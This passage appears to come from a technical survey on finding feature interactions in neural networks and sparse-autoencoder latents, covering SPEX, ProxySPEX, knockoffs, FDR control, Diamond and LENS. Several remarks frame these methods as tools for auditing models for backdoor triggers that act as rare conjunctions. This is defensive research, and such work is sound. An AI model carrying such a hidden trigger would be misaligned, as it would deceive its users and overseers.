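|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None of the three | 0 | None of the three | 0 |
| 2 | Star, company | 6 | Star, coffee | 4 |
| 3 | Coffee, company | 6 | Company | 6 |
| 4 | Star, coffee | 4 | All three | 10 |

The next step averages the four scores four times, each time with a different sign pattern. With only four runs, many parities have identical values across them, so their coefficients add up in the same average, or bin.

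| Signs for runs 1 to 4 | First design | Coefficients in the bin | Second design | Coefficients in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 4 | Constant | 5 | Constant (4), star and coffee (1) |
| + − + − | −1 | Star | −2 | Star (−1), coffee (−1) |
| + + − − | −1 | Coffee | −3 | Company |
| + − − + | −2 | Company (−3), star and coffee (1) | 0 | None |

To identify the contents of a bin, the experimenter repeats the four runs with one feature flipped, so it is on wherever it was off and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its set includes that feature and otherwise stays the same. The −3 in the second design changes sign only when the company feature flips, so it belongs to that feature alone. The −2 in the first design becomes −4 when "star" flips and +4 when the company feature flips. A single coefficient would keep its size, so this bin must contain more than one.

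SPEX already has the company coefficient from the second design, so it subtracts that value from the mixed bin, leaving −2 − (−3) = 1. The remainder changes sign when either "star" or "coffee" flips, which identifies the pair. The algorithm repeats this until it can't decode any more bins. Each of the two designs has four masks, and each mask has one unflipped and ten flipped versions, so the method takes at most 88 runs.

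SPEX flips groups of features, because flipping them one at a time would take too many runs for long inputs. It chooses the groups with an error-correcting code, a scheme for restoring messages that arrive with some wrong bits. The sign changes then identify the members of the set, even if noise has corrupted a few of the signs. For about 1,000 features, SPEX uses 56 versions of each mask, 256 bins and three designs, for a total of 43,008 runs. The code tolerates five errors, and each member of the set counts as one, so with this setting SPEX can't decode a set of more than five features.

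### An AND spread over several terms

Each bin averages 256 outputs, so independent noise of size σ shrinks to σ/16, whereas it would grow in a Möbius coefficient. But SPEX has to find every Fourier term of an AND. In the example, "star and coffee" has a strength of 4 but appears as four terms of size 1, including its share of the constant. A five-way AND of strength 1 becomes 32 terms of size 1/32, which are much harder to distinguish from noise.

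Kang and colleagues convert the results back to ANDs with the formula

a(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

This gives 4 × 1 = 4 for the pair and −2 × (−1 + 1) = 0 for "star" alone, as it should. If the search had missed the pair's coefficient, the formula would give 2 for "star", 2 for "coffee" and 0 for the pair, so the conjunction would look like two separate effects.

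### Faithfulness on long inputs

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the recovered terms explain on 10,000 new random masks. They compared SPEX with regressions limited to single features, or to single features and pairs. HotpotQA questions require information from several sentences in different articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph.

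| Task | Features per input | Runs per input | SPEX | Best single-feature fit | Pairwise fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| | 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 22,000–28,000 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |
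| DROP | 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible |

The perfect score for the shortest reviews is expected because an input of up to 14 words has fewer possible masks than the design has runs. On inputs of moderate length, SPEX was only slightly better than the pairwise regression, and on HotpotQA it was slightly worse. The main advantage of SPEX is that it still works when listing all the pairs takes too long. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

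As with the additivity residual, a good score on random masks is little evidence that a surrogate has captured rare conjunctions. It could miss a five-word conjunction entirely and still have a high R².

### ProxySPEX and its trees

Tens of thousands of runs per input is too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by assuming a hierarchy, in which a set of features with a large Fourier coefficient usually has subsets with large coefficients too. They checked this on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time from its set and counted how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. The average rate was consistently above 80 per cent.

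ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are a sum of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Because a tree chooses one feature at a time, it learns hierarchical interactions easily. The trees then stand in for the network, and a recursive rule gives their exact Fourier coefficients. At a split on feature i, let L and R be the coefficients of the branches where i is off and on. Then, for every set S without i,

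F(S) = (L(S) + R(S))/2 and F(S with i) = (L(S) − R(S))/2.

Suppose a tree predicts 4 if both "star" and "coffee" are on, and 0 otherwise. It splits on "star" first, then splits on "coffee" if "star" is on. The "coffee" split has a constant of 2 and a "coffee" coefficient of −2. Combining this with the zero branch at the "star" split gives a constant of 1 and coefficients of −1 for each feature and 1 for the pair. The AND contributed the same coefficients in the SPEX example. ProxySPEX sums each coefficient across all the trees and keeps the largest ones, since about 200 were enough to preserve faithfulness.

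Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. For n features, they used between two and eight times n log₂ n runs, which is 768 to 3,072 for 64 features and 9,216 to 36,864 for 512. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a sparse regression on single features. In the sentiment and captioning tasks, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but was only three to five times faster.

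### Which interactions the trees miss

A pure AND satisfies the hierarchy assumption perfectly, because all its Fourier coefficients are equally large. The 80 per cent figure is therefore to be expected from a model that computes many ANDs.

The assumption fails for parities. Like other greedy searches, the trees fail on them because no first split improves the predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on an artificial function made of ten random five-way parities with no smaller terms. SPEX does not need the smaller terms, so in principle it can recover such a function.

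Large ANDs satisfy the assumption but are still easy to miss. Each Fourier coefficient of a ten-way AND is 1/1,024 of the AND's strength. Only about five masks in 5,000 keep all ten features, so the trees have very few examples to learn from.

Even when the trees predict well, their interactions may differ from the network's. If two features never appear on the same path through a tree, the method reports an interaction of exactly zero. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the interactions in the trees' remaining errors and adds them back. This method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX in tests on 54 datasets. But the correction becomes noisy as the interaction order rises. The paper recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1) for order-k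 interactions among n features. For triples among 1,000 features, the second condition requires far more than a million runs.

### Are strong interactions really few?

SPEX can fail if many coefficients are large. Kang and colleagues base their expectation that few are large partly on work by a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University on Möbius coefficients, which the group calls Harsanyi interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that strong interactions are few under three conditions:

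- No interaction has an order above some limit M.
- The average output never falls as the number of unmasked features rises.
- Masking does not reduce the average output too sharply. With m′ features kept instead of m, at least a share (m′/m)^p of it remains, for some constant p.

The number of strong interactions of order k then grows roughly as n raised to a power close to p, unless positive and negative interactions nearly cancel. Without such a limit, the number could grow as nᵏ. In three language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5. With ten words per sentence, an average of 29 to 51 of the 1,024 possible interactions exceeded 5 per cent of the largest one. The theoretical limit was 184 to 293. About 10 to 15 per cent of sentences did not meet the second condition, but their interactions were also fairly sparse.

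An isolated conjunction violates the third condition. If the output depends only on "star AND coffee", keeping a single feature always gives zero, which the condition rules out for every p. Yet this function has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, so it is as sparse as possible. The conditions are therefore sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. They describe models whose confidence declines gradually as features are masked, unlike a backdoor that stops working when one part of the trigger is missing.

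*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) reports the latest tests, on image classifiers, language models and a model for 3D shapes. Ten features give 2,048 AND and OR coefficients, of which an average of 10 to 79 were strong, depending on the model. The 100 largest coefficients reproduced the outputs on all masks with an R² of 0.997.

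One objection is that the fitting procedure favours sparse answers, because it chooses the mix of ANDs and ORs whose coefficients have the smallest total size. With 2,048 coefficients for only 1,024 outputs, it can always set at least half the coefficients to zero, even when the outputs are random noise. Li and Zhang also let the fit miss each output by up to about 5 per cent of the difference between the intact and fully masked outputs, explicitly to make the explanation more concise. This tolerance helps remove noise from high-order interactions, as *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) points out, but it can also remove weak interactions that are real. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses the same kind of fit.

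Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that their objective encourages sparsity, but argue that whether the result is sparse is still an empirical question. They are right that the procedure alone would not reduce 2,048 coefficients to a few dozen for an arbitrary function. The R² of 0.997 is less impressive, because a complete pairwise model of ten features needs only 10 single terms and 45 pairs, and the fit allows 100 terms. A network with many weak pairwise interactions and no strong conjunctions could therefore score as high. Applying the same fit to untrained networks would show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

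The SPEX results provide a check in another basis, but they are also ambiguous. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX recovered an average of only 82 coefficients, which left 29 per cent of the variance unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from many small coefficients that the method cannot separate.

Ren and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Deng and colleagues that networks have difficulty learning middle-order interactions. "Order" there is the number of other features present while two features interact, not the size of a conjunction. Zhang, Ren and Lou provide more direct evidence about conjunction size, which is what "order" means in their results. They trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset. More than 70 per cent of the first-order effects in one also appeared in the other, compared with about 33 per cent of the sixth-order effects. High-order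 interactions also grew stronger as the network overfitted. Large conjunctions may therefore often be memorised patterns, but auditors still have reason to examine them, because a backdoor is also a memorised pattern.

### From words to attention heads and latents

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 96 heads from three neighbouring layers, switched off random subsets 5,000 times, and measured accuracy on 120 history questions. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used the recovered interactions to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining questions, the pruned model was more accurate than one pruned with a single-feature regression, in early, middle and late layers.

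Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones. The ablation method may explain part of this. After switching off some heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, so removing one head changed the contribution of every other active head in the layer. This creates interactions even if the heads would otherwise act independently.

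Finding important heads does not always require interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single-feature method that searched all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B for those important to mathematics. With 300 runs, it did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 runs on 96 heads. However, ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues had used. The test also measured the damage from removing five heads, not whether either method had found the right interactions.

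SAE latents are harder to test than heads because there are so many of them. Latents that are inactive on a prompt can be left out, since removing them changes nothing. If 64 are active on one token, ProxySPEX's formula gives 768 to 3,072 runs, which is manageable. A prompt of 100 tokens can have 6,400 active latents, counting each token separately. SPEX would then take about 51,000 runs, and ProxySPEX about 160,000 even at its lowest setting. The 16 latents that Ma and colleagues used to measure additivity form only 696 sets of up to three, so a regression can include them all without either method.

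A second difficulty is that the masks remove half the features on average. Text with half its words missing is unusual, and an activation without half its latents may be unlike anything the network normally produces. The recovered coefficients are averages over these states, so they may not describe the intact network. One could train the trees on masks that keep each latent 90 per cent of the time. All five latents in a five-way conjunction would then be present in 59 per cent of runs instead of 3 per cent, although more of the conjunction's effect would look additive.

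Finally, each analysis explains the output on one prompt and can include only features that are active there. Latents have an advantage over words because the same latent can be active on many prompts, so an experimenter can count how often an interaction recurs. Zhang, Ren and Lou counted recurring interactions between nine labelled parts of the face in 50 photographs. The 100 most common interactions included 83 per cent of the strong ones in an average photograph. SAE latents may recur much less consistently, because most are active on only a small share of prompts.

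## Controlling false discoveries among interactions

Testing all 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents at the 5 per cent level would give about 6.7 million positive results even if no latents interacted, and testing every triple would give about 37 billion.

### Corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent, a pair is accepted only if its p-value is below 0.05 ÷ 134 million, or about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate must then lie about 6.3 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2. There are more than 5,000 times as many triples as pairs, but the threshold for them rises only to 7.5. Strong conjunctions can therefore still pass. With 100 joint tokens, for example, the smallest contrast that a test usually detects rises from 0.14 to about 0.36.

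P-values this small are hard to compute. With only 100 joint tokens, the normal approximation may be far off at 6 standard errors. Simulation avoids the approximation, but a p-value from B simulated data sets cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so reaching the threshold would take about 2.7 billion simulated data sets. For tests that retrain a model on each simulated data set, *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) estimates that reporting three of 1,225 pairs would take about 63,000 retrainings, or five days on one GPU.

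Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix a test of the wrong hypothesis. For example, the broad unit's contrast in firing rates would easily pass the Bonferroni threshold, even though that unit often fires on "star" alone.

A researcher who plans to check every reported pair may accept some false ones and control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with kq/m, where q is the target FDR. It finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and reports the first k pairs. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) does the same after dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. Here are both for ten pairs, with q = 0.1:

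| Rank | p-value | BH limit | BY limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.055 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
| 8–10 | 0.38 to 0.91 | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.027 to 0.034 |

BH selects six pairs. The fifth is included even though its p-value exceeds its own limit, because the sixth p-value is within its limit. BY selects four pairs, and Bonferroni at the same level selects the three with p-values below 0.01. For 134 million pairs, BY's divisor is about 19. For 1,000 of them to be selected at q = 0.1, the weakest would need to be about 5.0 standard errors from zero under BH and 5.5 under BY.

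BH's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent, while BY's holds under any dependence. Tests of pairs are dependent because each latent belongs to 16,383 pairs and all the tests use the same tokens and target. If an unmeasured topic makes "star" appear to interact with "coffee", it may well do the same for "star" and "tea", so false findings tend to come in clusters. The FDR is an average over repetitions of the study. A procedure that reports no false pairs in nine studies out of ten, and only false pairs in the tenth, has an FDR of 10 per cent. A long list of pairs that all contain the same latent is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests.

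### Selecting and testing on separate data

These corrections count every pair that could have been reported, not just those formally tested. If a researcher ranks all 134 million pairs by their contrast, keeps the top 100 and corrects for only 100 tests, the threshold is 0.0005. Even if no pair interacts, the top 100 will have p-values of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ or less, so all of them will pass. Informal selection causes the same problem. Someone who notices "star" and "coffee" in a latent's top examples and then tests the pair on those same examples is likely to confirm it.

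Sample splitting avoids this by choosing candidates on one part of the data and testing them on another. Because the candidates are fixed before the test, the p-values are valid no matter how the researcher chose the candidates, and correcting for 100 tests is enough. The split should assign whole documents, not individual tokens, to each part.

Splitting the data does not make weak interactions easier to find if both halves use the same test. To rank among the top 100 in the first half, a pair has to beat nearly all of 134 million chance results. That takes about 5 standard errors in half the data, equivalent to 7 in the full data, which is more than the 6.3 that Bonferroni requires. Splitting is more useful when the selection draws on other information, such as the network's weights, or when the final test is an ablation that would take too much compute to run on millions of pairs.

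Guo and colleagues used such a split for single latents. They selected latents by applying BH to tests of association on 7,063 prompts, then measured the effects of interventions on another 1,755 prompts. Their results also show why the final test should be an intervention. In an example they picked after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent most strongly associated with the output barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the latent ranked 23rd by association raised it from 35 to 40 per cent.

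### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values, which suits neural networks because the importance scores of their inputs have no known null distribution. Each variable gets a knockoff, a synthetic copy that keeps its correlations with the other variables but adds no information about the outcome. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs unchanged.

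Suppose "star" and "coffee" have a correlation of 0.6. The knockoff of "coffee" must then have a correlation of 0.6 with both "star" and the knockoff of "star". Its correlation with "coffee" can be lower, which makes the two easier to tell apart. If both knockoffs are equally correlated with their originals, that correlation can be as low as 0.2. If "star" and "coffee" had a correlation of 0.95, that minimum would rise to 0.9, and a variable would be hard to distinguish from its knockoff. *False Discovery Rate Control in Cancer Biomarker Selection Using Knockoffs* also notes that power declines as correlations rise.

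The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate the knockoffs without using the outcome.
2. Fit one model to the variables and knockoffs together, and record an importance score for each, such as the absolute size of its coefficient.
3. For each variable, calculate W, its own score minus its knockoff's score.
4. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and report the variables with W ≥ t.

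An irrelevant variable is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many irrelevant variables have large positive ones. If the 21 values furthest from zero include one negative, the ratio is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, and the procedure can report the other 20 variables at q = 0.1. Adding 1 to the number of negatives makes the guarantee hold in finite samples, and this version of the rule is called knockoff+.

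The added 1 also keeps the numerator from falling below 1, so at q = 0.1 the procedure reports either nothing or at least ten variables. An auditor looking for a single planted conjunction would get an empty list or one that is mostly false. If the follow-up tests are easy to run, a higher target may make more sense, and q = 0.5 allows lists as short as two variables.

According to *Gradient boosting with knockoff filters*, the original 2015 knockoff filter assumed a linear model of the outcome, and a 2018 extension introduced "model-X" knockoffs. These require the joint distribution of the variables but no model of the outcome.

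### The first use on SAE latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied model-X knockoffs to SAE latents to find those in Pythia-70M that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. From a dictionary of 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 labelled examples and used logistic regression to compute their importance scores. With q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 latents. If the guarantee holds, at most about 13 of these should be false on average.

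The false discovery guarantee may not hold, because the knockoffs came from a Gaussian model that matches only the latents' means and covariances. A latent is never negative and is exactly zero on many inputs, whereas its Gaussian copy can be negative and is almost never exactly zero, so swapping the two visibly changes the data. This mismatch could favour irrelevant latents, because such a latent may help a linear classifier approximate a nonlinear effect of the relevant ones, while its knockoff, which preserves only its correlations with them, cannot. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian surrogate in the abstract but claims in the introduction that the method does not assume normality.

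It is uncertain how much this matters. *False Discovery Rate Control in Cancer Biomarker Selection Using Knockoffs* found that Gaussian knockoffs seemed robust on non-Gaussian data, but the data were gene measurements, not SAE latents. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists FDR control under a wrong or unknown distribution as a current research question. One could check robustness for SAEs by simulating outcomes that depend on a few chosen latents and counting the false selections.

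The preselection of 512 latents did not use the sentiment labels, so it does not bias the test as selecting on the outcome would. But it excluded more than 98 per cent of the dictionary, including the rarely active latents that are most likely to represent conjunctions. Seven of the ten highest-scoring latents were active on more than half of the inputs. A selected latent's score may also be due to its correlation with an excluded latent.

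Knockoffs are sampled randomly, and the study used a single seed, so it is unclear how many of the 129 latents would be selected again with another draw. In *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) train their model many times and select input variables by vote. Repeating the SAE study with new knockoffs would be a simple check of its stability.

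A latent can be relevant and still go unselected, so Enkhbayar's interpretation of the 383 unselected latents as noise or spurious correlations does not follow. The method tests whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511. If an SAE has split one sentiment feature into two nearly identical latents, neither adds much, and the method may reject both. The method also seems to have missed some relevant latents in this study. W was positive for 332 of the 512 latents, so at most 180 were negative. Irrelevant latents should have as many negative values as positive ones, so at most about 180 of the positive values came from irrelevant latents. That leaves at least about 152 relevant latents, more than the 129 the method selected.

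Enkhbayar also treats the latents with the most negative W as misleading patterns, but irrelevant latents produce such values by chance, and the method uses those values to estimate its errors. The paper presents it as a strong signal that the average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average magnitude of W among the others, but selecting the top quarter of Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2.

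The study tested single latents against human labels. It therefore did not test for conjunctions or test whether Pythia-70M uses any of the selected latents.

### From single features to pairs

After training a model on the variables and their knockoffs and scoring every pair of inputs for interaction, we cannot use the pairs that contain a knockoff as controls. Common interaction scores are higher when both features matter individually, even if they do not interact. Suppose the outcome is the sum of "star" and "coffee", and the scores are as follows.

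| Pair | Single scores | Reported pair score | Pair score ÷ √(product of single scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" and "coffee" | 4 and 9 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
| "Star" and knockoff of "coffee" | 4 and 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| Knockoff of "star" and "coffee" | 0.01 and 9 | 0.030 | 0.1 |
| Both knockoffs | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The original pair scores far above every control, although its two features do not interact. A knockoff has no main effect, so a pair containing a knockoff is not a fair comparison.

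Chen, Noble and Lu (2023), in *DeepROCK*, proposed the correction in the last column. It works perfectly here because the false part of each score is proportional to the square root of the product. In their simulations, uncorrected scores failed to control the FDR, while corrected scores kept it well below the target. But dividing by the single scores can inflate the scores of pairs of irrelevant features, which are all close to zero before the division. Gao and Sun show this for a related measure, H², which divides the interaction by the total variation of the pair's joint effect. Among its top 15 pairs, 88 per cent of the false ones joined two irrelevant features.

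*DeepROCK* was a forerunner of Diamond, a method that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, designed for many types of model. Diamond estimates the correction from the data in what the paper calls non-additivity distillation. It models the reported score of features i and j as

eᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + gᵢ(eᵢ) + gⱼ(eⱼ) + b(i, j) + noise,

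where eᵢ and eⱼ are the single scores, the functions g are flexible curves, and b allows for features that score highly whatever the outcome. Most pairs do not interact, so a regression over all pairs mainly learns the part of the score that has nothing to do with interactions. The residual serves as the estimate of sᵢⱼ, the interaction.

This correction adds one term per feature, so it cannot fully remove a false score that depends on the product of the two single scores. An additive fit to the three control pairs in the table would predict 0.020 + 0.030 − 0.001 = 0.049 for "star" and "coffee", and the remaining 0.551 would look like an interaction.

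Diamond then ranks the pairs by their residuals and estimates how many above a threshold are false. If one feature in a false pair is relevant, the pair is as likely to contain the other feature as its knockoff. If neither is relevant, there are four equally likely versions of the pair: one with two originals, two with one knockoff and one with two knockoffs. Diamond therefore estimates the number of false original pairs by subtracting the number of pairs with two knockoffs from the number with exactly one. For example, if 100 original pairs, 19 pairs with one knockoff and 5 with two pass the threshold, the estimate is 19 − 5 = 14 false pairs, or 14 per cent of the original pairs.

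The count of false pairs leaves out those in which both features are relevant but do not interact, so Diamond depends on distillation to remove them. The count also lacks the 1 that knockoff+ adds. Diamond can therefore report a single pair, but the argument behind the finite-sample guarantee no longer applies.

### How Diamond performs

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten known functions with 30 features, of which at most ten affected the outcome. Each data set had 20,000 samples, and the target FDR was q = 0.2. Over 20 repetitions per function, Diamond kept the average FDR below the target with every type of model they tried, but it did not do so without distillation.

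Three alternatives also failed. Two used p-values from the permutation test of Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, one with BH and the other with BY. BY is valid under any dependence between tests, so its failure suggests that the p-values were wrong. The third applied knockoffs to single features and gave each pair the higher of its two features' estimated FDRs, which cannot distinguish an interaction from two main effects.

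Chen and colleagues report that Diamond controlled the FDR even with deliberately invalid knockoffs, made by shuffling each feature separately. This was a weak test, because they drew every feature from the same uniform distribution, apparently independently. When features are independent, shuffled copies approximately satisfy the swap condition. SAE latents are often strongly dependent, and shuffling each one separately would then break the condition.

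Gao and Sun, who propose a rival method, ran Diamond's official code on data with main effects but no interactions. With 50 features (1,225 pairs), the XGBoost version, which uses a model built from decision trees, reported at least one pair in 90 per cent of runs. Every reported pair is false in such data, so the FDR was 0.9 instead of the target of 0.2. In 96 per cent of the false pairs, both features had main effects, an error that distillation should prevent. Gao and Sun also confirmed that the FDR stayed below the target on Diamond's own ten functions. Diamond may therefore work well when a model has many real interactions but still raise false alarms when it has none. This is a serious weakness for auditing a model that may have no backdoor.

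Their own method, LENS, trains two models on separate data. For each pair, it tabulates the average prediction at every combination of the two features' values and subtracts the row and column averages to isolate the interaction. On a third part of the data, it tests whether the second model reproduces the first model's pattern. The reproduced interaction must be at least a quarter as strong as the original and at least 2 per cent of the spread of the predictions. LENS then applies BY to all pairs. On data without interactions, it reported a pair in 7 of 120 runs with XGBoost.

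Replication removes chance errors, but not errors that both models share. Without the 2 per cent minimum, LENS kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs when it used neural networks on data with no interactions, because both networks had learned the same small distortions. Similarly, two SAEs may merge "star" and "coffee" into one latent, so finding that latent twice would not show that the network itself combines them.

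The minimum strength also makes LENS unsuitable for most rare conjunctions. If two independent features are each on for one token in a thousand, the interaction part of their AND has a standard deviation of about a thousandth of the AND's full effect. To reach the minimum strength, the conjunction would have to change the output by about 20 times the usual spread of the predictions.

Diamond also cannot separate direct interactions from transitive ones, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If A interacts with B, and B with C, it may also report an interaction between A and C. They explain the reported interaction between two fruit-fly proteins, Twist and Zeste, this way, and maintain that transitive pairs still count as non-additive interactions. However, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ is the sum of a part without x₃ and a part without x₁, so x₁ and x₃ do not interact under the paper's definition. A transitive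 pair is therefore a false discovery unless the function also contains a term that joins the two features.

### Triples and hierarchical testing

Both knockoff methods for interactions cover only pairs, and their papers leave larger sets to future work. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions* describes causal relationships in disease as the next goal for Diamond, which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. No published method appears to control the FDR for pairs or triples of SAE latents. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, roughly 300,000 times as many as the 435 candidate pairs in Diamond's simulations.

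One could extend Diamond's count to triples by taking the number with exactly one knockoff, minus the number with two, plus the number with three. Extending distillation would be harder, because it would have to remove the effects of pairs as well as single features. Otherwise, if "star" and "coffee" interact, adding any other relevant feature could produce an apparent three-way interaction.

A hierarchical search tests only the triples whose three pairs all passed. This takes far fewer tests than trying every triple, since 1,000 passing pairs can form at most about 14,000 such triples. If the triples are tested on new data, the usual corrections control the FDR among them, even if many of the selected pairs were false discoveries. If both steps use the same data, controlling the FDR among pairs does not guarantee any control among triples.

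The hierarchy also doesn't guarantee that real triples reach the second step. If each pair has an independent 80 per cent chance of passing, all three pass only 51 per cent of the time. The pairs may be much weaker than the triple, as in an AND of three rare features. Gao and Sun found such weak pairs in the ten functions used to test Diamond. Of the 104 pairs that counted as true interactions, 40 were weaker than 2 per cent of the function's spread, and 38 of those came from splitting a larger interaction into pairs.

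Enkhbayar suggests that future work use a different hierarchy, testing groups of latents before their individual members. Dividing 16,384 latents into 128 equal groups gives only 8,128 pairs of groups. However, a guarantee on false discoveries among pairs of groups does not extend to pairs of latents. Two groups of 128 latents contain 16,384 cross-group pairs, and reporting that the two groups interact would count as a correct discovery even if only one of those pairs interacted.
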